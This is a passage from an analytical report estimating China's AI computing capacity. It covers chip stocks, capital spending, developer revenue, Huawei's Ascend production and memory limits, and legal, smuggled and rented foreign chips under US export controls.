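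ChinaTalk estimated its figure in two ways. One author added up the chips that China had bought legally, smuggled, produced or rented. Another worked backwards from the computing power needed to train China's models and serve their users. They compared results only after both had finished, and both estimates were about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but they were confident in the figure only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because little is known about smuggling and renting.

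Individual American companies have computing power on a similar scale. Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned around 5 million, more than twice the implied total for China. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used slightly less than half of them, because Google also rents chips to cloud customers and runs services such as recommendations.

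### Why estimates of the American lead differ

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, correctly describes this as an advantage in training compute, but the careers organisation 80,000 Hours wrongly repeats it as an advantage in AI computing power generally. For that to be true, the United States would need 74 million H100-equivalents, which is 16 times the institute's own estimate for China. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the whole industry had sold only about 40 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of September 2026.

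The United States can have a sevenfold lead over China in all AI chips and a 16-fold lead in training. American companies may devote a larger share of their chips to training, and some of China's chips are too weak or too scattered for large runs. The 16-fold figure is close to the roughly 14-fold gap between Grok 4 and GLM-4-Plus, though two models are not enough to confirm a national figure.

Ratios also depend on whether an analyst counts new chips or all existing ones. If purchases of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year accounts for 60% of all purchases to date. A country that received 15% of the world's new computing power until a year ago and 5% since then would now have 9% of the total stock. The American share is higher among the newest chips, at 78%, than in the total since 2022, at 72%.

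Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, close to the 72% located in the United States. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because some of the companies' chips are in other countries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that its data do not show who uses the chips, and that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train on. Judged by ownership, OpenAI and Anthropic would seem to have very little computing power.

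The most extreme ratio is from 80,000 Hours, which says that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. That would be a fair measure of the gap only if China had to rely entirely on its own chips. For a 10^27 FLOP run, the number of suitable chips that one company can use at the same time is a better measure than any of these figures. The gap between companies can be wider than the gap between countries if many developers share the smaller country's chips.

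### Capital spending

China's AI companies are spending heavily, though much less than their American rivals. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese spending on AI infrastructure will double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026 and rise another 39% to $193 billion in 2027. Heffernan quotes a lower Goldman Sachs estimate for 2026, and Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reports a third estimate, from the rating agency Moody's.

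| Estimate for 2026 | China | United States | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | $139 billion | About $800 billion | 5.8-fold |
| Goldman Sachs | $102 billion | $764 billion | 7.5-fold |
| Moody's | $140 billion | Over $785 billion | At least 5.6-fold |

Much of the difference between the two lower rows and the top one could come from which companies and spending each counts. Goldman Sachs covers four Chinese internet companies (Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent) and five American ones. Rhodium Group also counts Huawei, the three state telecoms operators, AI developers and independent data-centre companies, but tries to include only spending on AI infrastructure. Moody's covers leading Chinese technology companies and six American ones.

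Goldman's total for China looks too low. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent spent 208 billion yuan ($31 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. At that pace, they would spend $62 billion over the year, which leaves $40 billion of Goldman's total for ByteDance. But ByteDance plans to spend up to $70 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider. If it spends all of that in 2026, the four companies will spend about $132 billion, close to the Moody's figure.

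Forecasts have lagged behind the growth in China's AI spending. In late 2025, Goldman expected China's leading internet companies to invest a little over $70 billion in AI in 2026, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Moody's expects Chinese spending to grow more slowly after doubling this year and to reach $165 billion in 2027. Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026) reports that Moody's thinks American spending could approach $1 trillion that year.

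The four internet companies are in different positions:

- ByteDance has raised its plans the most. At the end of 2025 it intended to spend 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, only slightly more than the 150 billion of the previous year, according to Stocktwits' *China’s Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals*. The newer ceiling of $70 billion is about three times as high.
- Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan ($57 billion) over three years. It spent 126 billion in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. That is almost exactly a third of the plan, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that the total could rise.
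- Tencent nearly tripled its capital spending in the second quarter of 2026. BOFIT puts it at 53 billion yuan and Rhodium Group at 59 billion. Tencent also made 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments that quarter, which it counted under operating cash flow, so its capital spending alone understates what it is paying for AI.
- Baidu probably spends the least of the four. Its capital spending is part of the 208 billion yuan that it, Alibaba and Tencent spent in the first half of 2026.

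Enough hardware to finish a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days costs about $14.5 billion at American prices. This is around a tenth of Rhodium Group's estimate of Chinese spending in 2026 and a fifth of ByteDance's maximum. The largest Chinese companies are therefore limited less by money than by the supply of chips. Tencent's capital spending fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting chips. Chinese buyers may also get less computing power for their money if they have to use less efficient domestic chips or pay a premium to an intermediary.

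### Can the spending last?

AI revenue pays for only a small part of this investment. Six leading Chinese AI companies had combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $11 billion, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI estimates in EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). The revenue figures in the table come from 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. The gross margins and valuations are Rhodium Group estimates from 鞭牛士Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service.

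| Company | Annualised AI revenue | Gross margin | Valuation as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% | 21 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | | 34 |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | | |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | | |
| Zhipu | $1.8 billion | 26% | 46 |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | | 50 |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion | 45% | 163 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% | |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models and omit much of what AI earns them indirectly, for instance through advertising, so the true gap is somewhat smaller than tenfold. DeepSeek's multiple of 163 is out of date. Rhodium Group based it on revenue of about $500 million, and China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports a valuation of $74 billion, which is 74 times the newer revenue figure.

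Low prices explain more of the revenue gap than a shortage of users. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. MiniMax's apps had 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and about 6% of them paid, similar to roughly 5% for ChatGPT. But ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, while a standard subscription to MiniMax's video generator costs as little as 55 yuan, or about $8. MiniMax's gross margin on its consumer apps was only 4.7%, compared with 69.4% on its services for developers and businesses.

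Developers find it harder to raise prices on open models, because anyone with enough chips can download the model and sell access to it. For example, in August 2026 Zhipu released GLM 5.3 Flash at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among providers of the same model. Zhipu had 12 competitors within a day and 26 within three weeks, eight of them cheaper. Its share of the model's use fell from 88% to 22%, while total use grew by 17%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models, according to 张.

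Moonshot is trying to recover some of this money through its licence. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3 and have annual revenue above $20 million must sign a commercial agreement. Moonshot has reportedly sought up to 30% of the related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Moonshot may struggle to enforce the licence because it is legally unclear whether copyright covers a model's parameters.

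Prices have begun to rise anyway. DeepSeek raised its prices by 2.3 to 4.5 times in August 2026, according to *What does DeepSeek's doubling annualized revenue mean for China’s AI commercialization?*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. DeepSeek's expected annualised revenue then roughly doubled within a month. Zhipu's grew about twentyfold between January and August. If growth continues at close to these rates, Chinese start-ups will be able to afford much more in 2028 than their low 2026 revenue suggests.

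China's large technology companies are using up the cash from their other businesses. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had combined free cash flow (what remains after operating costs and capital spending) of 170 billion yuan in 2025, but minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. The five largest American cloud companies have also seen their free cash flow fall, from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They made up for it by raising $163 billion of debt in those six months, mostly through long-term bonds. Chinese companies have relied on bank loans and share sales instead, and Rhodium Group thinks further expansion probably depends on the stock market.

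The Chinese start-ups DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) from stock listings and private investors in the first eight months of 2026, about 20 times as much as they raised from private investors in all of 2025. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $50 billion in the same period. DeepSeek wants to raise another 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) and is preparing to list in Shanghai. A fall in share prices would hurt these start-ups much more than ByteDance or Alibaba, which have large, profitable businesses to draw on.

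The Chinese state could replace some private money, but it has favoured chips over AI developers. State funds and related institutions supplied about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. In chips and servers, state-backed investors supplied 47%, and banks, most of them state-owned, supplied another 14%. Rhodium Group expects the state to keep favouring chips. That would help with a 10^27 FLOP run mainly by increasing the supply of hardware, which developers would still have to pay to use.

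### How much goes to experiments

A final training run is a small part of a developer's research spending. MiniMax and Zhipu had to publish their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which allowed a comparison with OpenAI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated the share of each company's R&D compute spending that went to the final runs of released models.

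| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, models that the companies never released and other research.

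The two Chinese companies' total spending comes from their accounts, but the cost of their final training runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu calculated that cost from the total FLOP used to train each model. They assumed that each H800 chip cost $1.50 to $3 an hour and that utilisation was low, at 15% to 35% in pretraining and less in reinforcement learning. They also matched each period of spending with models released about three months later, because developers pay for computing well before they release a model.

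MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, close to Zhipu's. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves the research that led to them in the total.

In principle, a developer that trails the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can read their papers, train on their models' outputs or learn from a release that an approach works. MiniMax's figures fit this, but Zhipu's do not. With only three companies and wide error ranges, there is too little evidence to say whether followers need many fewer experiments. The shares are also shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than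 of the spending.

Renting the chips for a 10^27 FLOP run would cost $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion. If that were 9.6% to 22.6% of the developer's spending on research computing that year, the total would be $6 billion to $22 billion. ByteDance could afford this if it had the chips. DeepSeek's planned share sale would cover only the low end.

A smaller company could put a much larger share into one run, but it would risk wasting the money on a method it had not tested properly. Even all of Zhipu's $216 million would have paid for only 10% to 15% of a 10^27 FLOP run.

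## How many AI chips can China make?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce an estimated 5.9 million chips that year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6% at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

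Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power in Chinese-made AI chips, so the national total for 2026 is probably around 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 2026 chips alone could perform about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, enough for eleven runs of 10^27. But many customers share these chips, half of the chips are a version meant for running models for users, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that is running out.

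### From design to finished chip

China has many chip designers. Huawei, which designs the Ascend series, competes with Cambricon, which sells the 590 and is preparing a successor. Baidu and Alibaba have their own chip units, Kunlunxin and T-Head, and smaller designers include Biren, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. DIGITIMES (2026) reports that Iluvatar's newest chip beat Nvidia's H200, an H100 with better memory, on selected measures in Iluvatar's own benchmarks.

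Chinese chip designers, however, compete for the same memory and factory capacity, so more designs do not mean more chips. Epoch AI expects Baidu, Alibaba and others to take a growing share of Chinese-made memory, which would leave less for Huawei. A successful chip from Alibaba would change who gets computing power but have little effect on the national total.

The next step is to manufacture the processor, a piece of silicon called a die. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Huawei illicitly obtained nearly 3 million dies in 2023 and 2024 from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors. Huawei now relies much more on SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer.

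Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC uses older machines and builds up the finest patterns in several exposures, which takes longer and costs more. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030.

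SMIC also has to discard more of what it makes. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put the yield of its 7-nanometre-class process, the share of dies that work, below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Large dies suffer most, since each is more likely to contain a defect:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

At a defect density that gives a 137 mm² phone processor a yield of 70%, only 12% of 800 mm² dies work. This is probably why Huawei moved to smaller dies. Its main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². At the same defect density, the smaller dies raise the yield from 18% to 35%, and each wafer (the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut dies) gives more than three times as many working dies. The 950 is a weaker chip, though, equivalent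 to about 0.5 H100s compared with about 0.76 for the 910C.

Processor manufacturing is still not the tightest limit. At a 35% yield, one wafer supplies about 50 working dies, enough for 25 chips. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate includes about 1.1 million Ascend 950s, which would need roughly 4,400 wafers a month even if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, SMIC aims to expand fivefold over two years to 100,000 wafers a month at its two most advanced process levels, which implies that it started from about 20,000. Phone processors take many of those wafers, but Huawei is also adding its own factories.

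High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor, is much scarcer. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron dominate the market, and the United States restricted their sales to China in December 2024. China's main alternative is CXMT, its largest memory maker, which is only beginning to produce the stacks in volume. A smaller company, XMC, makes perhaps a tenth as many.

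Chinese chip designers have turned to the grey market for high-bandwidth memory, where it typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for an Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, up 20% to 50% from two months earlier.

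Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for a 950DT when it calculated that Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. At the new price of $37,000, the B300 offers more than six times as much. The 950DTs needed to complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days at 40% utilisation would cost about $21 billion, compared with $14.5 billion for an entire data centre of the same capacity at American prices.

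The last step is packaging, in which a company mounts the processor dies and the memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny connections. Every failure wastes working processors and memory, so a poor yield makes the memory shortage worse. China has large, experienced packaging companies, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, and can still import many of the tools it needs. Packaging will get harder as Huawei tries to put more silicon into each package.

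### Two versions of the Ascend 950

Huawei responded to the memory shortage by selling the same processor with two kinds of memory. The 950DT has high-bandwidth memory that can deliver 4 terabytes per second, while the 950PR's memory delivers 1.6. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper type that CXMT already makes in large quantities. Part of the evidence is a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory seems to sit too far from the processor to be high-bandwidth memory.

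Slow memory limits a chip less when it processes a prompt than when it writes an answer. In the first stage, called prefill, the chip processes all of the prompt's tokens together, so it can read a parameter from memory once and apply it to many tokens. Writing the answer depends on memory speed, because the chip has to read the parameters again for every new token. The 950PR is therefore a poor chip for writing answers, though it is good for prefill.

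Training involves both patterns. Pretraining handles many tokens together, much like prefill, but the chip must also update the parameters after each batch, which takes a lot of memory traffic for little arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate its attempts token by token. A 950PR takes about 80 milliseconds to read its entire memory once, compared with 36 for the larger version of the 950DT and 24 for an H100.

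The 950PR may still be usable for pretraining. Its memory is slower than the H100's, but its arithmetic is slower by about the same proportion. It can perform about 625 8-bit operations for every byte it reads from memory, compared with about 600 for the H100. A developer with no better option could probably pretrain on 950PRs at some loss of efficiency, so counting only 950DTs would understate China's training capacity.

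### Huawei's road map

In September, Huawei brought forward its next two chips (*Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation*, 2026). The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. The specifications below for the 950 series and the 970's speed come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, and the rest come from DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var*. The H100-equivalents are calculated from speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

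| Chip | Planned date | 8-bit speed (10^15 FLOP per second) | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 0.5 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 1.0 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | | | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| 970 | 2028 | 4 | 2.0 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

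The 960DT would match the H100's arithmetic speed more than four years after Nvidia began shipping that chip. By 2029 the 980 would have more and faster memory than Nvidia's Rubin, but the business news site Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Rubin's 8-bit speed is 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, well over twice the 980's. Nvidia will also have newer chips by 2029. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will stay three to four years behind in performance per chip until at least 2030.

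Most of the fourfold gain from Huawei's 950 to its 970 has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and both lower the yield. Shrinking transistors can't provide the full gain because the 970 will probably use SMIC's next process, N+4, which is only about 20% denser than N+3.

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack one layer of processor circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* reports a 53.5% gain in transistor density for the first phone chip to use it. Large AI chips are much harder to stack because both layers must work, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At the phone processor's defect density, both dies would work in about half of 137 mm² pairs but fewer than 2% of 800 mm² pairs, even before any bonding failures. AI chips also produce far more heat than phone chips.

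Epoch AI expects the first stacked Ascend, the 990, in 2030. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* reports that the 970 and 980 will have a new "Tao architecture". The name probably refers to Tau Scaling, Huawei's broader effort to cut the time that chips spend computing and moving data. Stacking is only one part of that effort, so the name need not mean that stacked chips will arrive before 2030. Nvidia plans to stack much denser circuits in its Feynman chips from 2028, so stacking alone is unlikely to let Huawei catch up.

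### Where the 2026 chips come from

Epoch AI built its estimate of 1.5 million chips by asking how many each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Memory source | Number | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
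| 950DT | Memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The 910C figure starts from about 13 million foreign memory stacks that Chinese companies bought before the controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes per stack. Earlier chips used about 122 million gigabytes, including memory lost to packaging failures. The remainder is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Smuggled memory allows another 150,000, because it replaces stockpiled memory that Huawei would otherwise have used in 2025. Huawei cannot use the old stacks in the 950DT, its best training chip.

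The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, and Epoch AI labels it speculative. Epoch AI assumed that two memory distributors' revenue above its normal level came from illicit sales, and converted that excess into memory at $15 per gigabyte. The number of 950DTs with Chinese memory depends heavily on timing, because CXMT is expanding so fast. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each year's forecast capacity only at the end of that year, and that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing a chip. Together these assumptions cut the 2026 figure to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

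The total is roughly consistent with Huawei's expected revenue. At Huawei's prices from early in the year, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in about 84 billion yuan ($12.5 billion). Tom's Hardware reported in May that Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026. This is only weak support for the total, because the 750,000 figure is Huawei's own reported production target.

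Actual deliveries could be lower. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the number of 950PRs on the market was not yet large and that the 950DT was still in testing. He expected 950DT systems to be available in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026), an interview on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Some of the chips in the 2026 estimate will therefore not reach developers until 2027.

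DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 950DTs in a single data centre, according to Yeniçağ's *DeepSeek ve Huawei yapay zeka çip tasarımında güçlerini birleştiriyor*. That is half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, or about 81,000 H100-equivalents. If DeepSeek could reach 40% utilisation across all of them, they could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about a year.

### Production from 2027 to 2030

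With the foreign stockpile gone, Huawei's supply of good training chips will depend on CXMT. Epoch AI uses forecasts from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of this memory will fall from 75% to 65% over the period as other Chinese chip designers expand.

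If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would rise to just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia's would approach 100 million. The uncertainty is wide, but even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together, these make a nearly 200-fold gap in computing power. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11-fold, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to ninefold, so the overall gap is still about 100-fold.

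Huawei's design choices add to the problem. The 960DT can do twice as much arithmetic as the 950DT, but it has three times the memory of the 96-gigabyte version that Epoch AI expects for 2026. A given supply of memory therefore yields about a third less computing power in 960DTs than in those 950DTs. Huawei could release a version of the 960DT with less memory, as Nvidia is considering for one of its chips, but large models would then need more chips to hold them.

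The 2028 estimate is probably too low as a forecast of Huawei's total AI chip output. It leaves out smuggled memory and chips with slower memory, and Epoch AI saw no sign in the earlier road map that Huawei would keep making the slower kind. But the September plan includes the 960PR, whose memory is a quarter as fast as the 960DT's, which suggests that Huawei will keep selling a version with cheaper memory. If Huawei made 750,000 960PRs in a year and each matched the 960DT in 8-bit arithmetic, they would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

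Smuggled memory could raise output further. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much memory in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. This would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100-equivalents, still only 11% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is much rougher and rests on optimistic assumptions. It assumes that China's memory makers will together process 2 million wafers a month and devote 30% of them to high-bandwidth memory, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Some analysts expect only 1.4 million wafers a month, which would reduce the range to about 8 to 13 million if nothing else changed.

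The 2030 calculation also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with a 4-bit speed of 16 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Huawei has since announced a 4-bit speed of 28 × 10^15, but its announced 8-bit speed is only 7.2 × 10^15, below the 8 × 10^15 that would normally go with the assumed 4-bit speed. The higher 4-bit speed will mostly benefit companies that run finished models in 4-bit arithmetic, and does little for training in 8-bit or 16-bit.

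These totals are small compared with Nvidia's but large compared with what a single run needs. In 2028, a cluster that could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days at 40% utilisation would take about 29% of Huawei's output of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. A cluster that took nine months would need 11%. By 2030, either cluster would take only a small share of output, even in the lower range.

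### Why forecasts differ

McGuire published his estimate in December 2025, with a median case and an aggressive one.

| Estimate of Huawei's output | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, aggressive | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI, median | 800,000 | 1.5 million | |

The median case already looks too low. Epoch AI's later figure for 2025 equals McGuire's aggressive one and is four times the 200,000 chips that the US Commerce Department expected China to make that year. Huawei's sales also support the higher numbers, since it has installed more than 1,000 systems that can each hold 384 of its 910Cs, or about 384,000 chips if all are full size. The low forecasts probably underestimated how much foreign memory Huawei had. SemiAnalysis, for instance, thought in 2025 that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies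 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it would run short of memory.

McGuire's comparison with Nvidia has held up better than his chip count. Even in his aggressive case, Huawei makes only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving quickly. But he assumed that Huawei would make only 950s in 2027. The 960DT is twice as powerful and is now due early that year, so the 2027 share could be somewhat higher if Huawei can get enough memory for it.

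*Escape Velocity* (2026), by the technology research firm Futurum, is far more optimistic. It forecasts that further American export controls will no longer hold back China's supply of memory and processors by 2028, or its software by 2030. Futurum and Epoch AI disagree mainly about how soon Chinese factories will improve. Futurum expects SMIC to achieve good yields on a 5-nanometre process by the end of 2027 and CXMT to produce HBM4, the current generation of high-bandwidth memory, by 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at 5 to 7 nanometres through 2030. On memory, it infers from the 970's specifications that Huawei expects its suppliers to be between HBM4 and the previous generation at the end of 2028.

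Futurum also sets a lower standard for success. It asks whether Huawei's chips will come within a generation of the Nvidia chips already in use, whereas Epoch AI and McGuire compare new production. Both could be right, since China might have enough chips for most purposes while making a small fraction of Nvidia's total.

Futurum's evidence on quantities is weak. It relies on a twentyfold rise in CXMT's revenue between early 2023 and late 2025, but CXMT devotes less than a tenth of its wafers to high-bandwidth memory. Futurum also credits Huawei with $4.73 billion of AI chip revenue in the last quarter of 2025. At that pace, Huawei's annual AI chip revenue would be about $19 billion, far more than the $12 billion it reportedly expected for 2026.

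Huawei's statements about supply have become more cautious. In August 2025 a board member, Tao Jingwen, said that Chinese hardware companies should already be able to overcome most US limits, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. A year later, Xu said that Huawei could not make enough chips even for Chinese customers and had no plans to expand broadly abroad, as reported in Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. He also believed that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in market share in China, but Huawei gave no data. A larger share would be weak evidence of high volume, because Nvidia's sales there are restricted.

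Huawei has not said how many 960DTs it can make, so earlier launch dates do not establish how many AI chips China can produce. Huawei will present its own design for high-bandwidth memory at a conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), but it will still need factories to produce the memory. Xu expects the world's supply of AI hardware to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's to take somewhat longer.

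## How many foreign chips can Chinese developers use?

Chinese developers buy foreign AI chips legally, buy smuggled ones, or rent them in other countries. Central estimates for these three channels total 1.4 million to 2 million H100-equivalents, roughly twice what Huawei will produce in 2026. But by early December, Nvidia had stopped shipping the best chip it could legally sell to China, and a new American rule threatened most of the renting.

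| Channel | H100-equivalents | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 chips bought in 2024 and 2025 | About 220,000 | China restricts new imports |
| H200 chips delivered to mainland China in 2026 | Probably tens of thousands | Nvidia has stopped shipments |
| Chips smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Still on sale, at high prices |
| Chips rented abroad | About 560,000 to 1.1 million | Large rentals need a US licence |

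The range for rented chips comes from two estimates. ChinaTalk estimates that renting supplies about a fifth of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the Institute for Progress estimates that it supplies 24% of 4.6 million. The table omits legal purchases before 2024, smuggling in 2026 and weaker graphics cards.

### Legal purchases

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower connections between chips, such as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. In October 2023 a second set of rules closed this gap by removing connection speed from the test for which chips were restricted (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023). The new test also covered performance relative to a chip's area, to stop buyers from combining many small chips instead. Companies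 headquartered in China now needed a licence even when they bought through subsidiaries abroad.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to around 220,000 H100s, before the US Commerce Department began requiring licences in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That works out at about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, whereas an entire American data centre costs about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. The United States lifted the restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports.

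President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so each one counts as one H100-equivalent. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the conditions included independent testing in the United States and a 25% tariff. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, also required a list of any Chinese companies that would use the chips remotely.

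Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips under this policy between December 2025 and May 2026. The Commerce Department approved about 879,000, a mixture of H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Huawei's total 2026 output is equivalent to about the same number of H100s. Tencent and ByteDance each had approval for roughly 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. At 40% utilisation, 150,000 of these chips could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in a little over six months, if a developer could get the Nvidia and AMD chips to work together.

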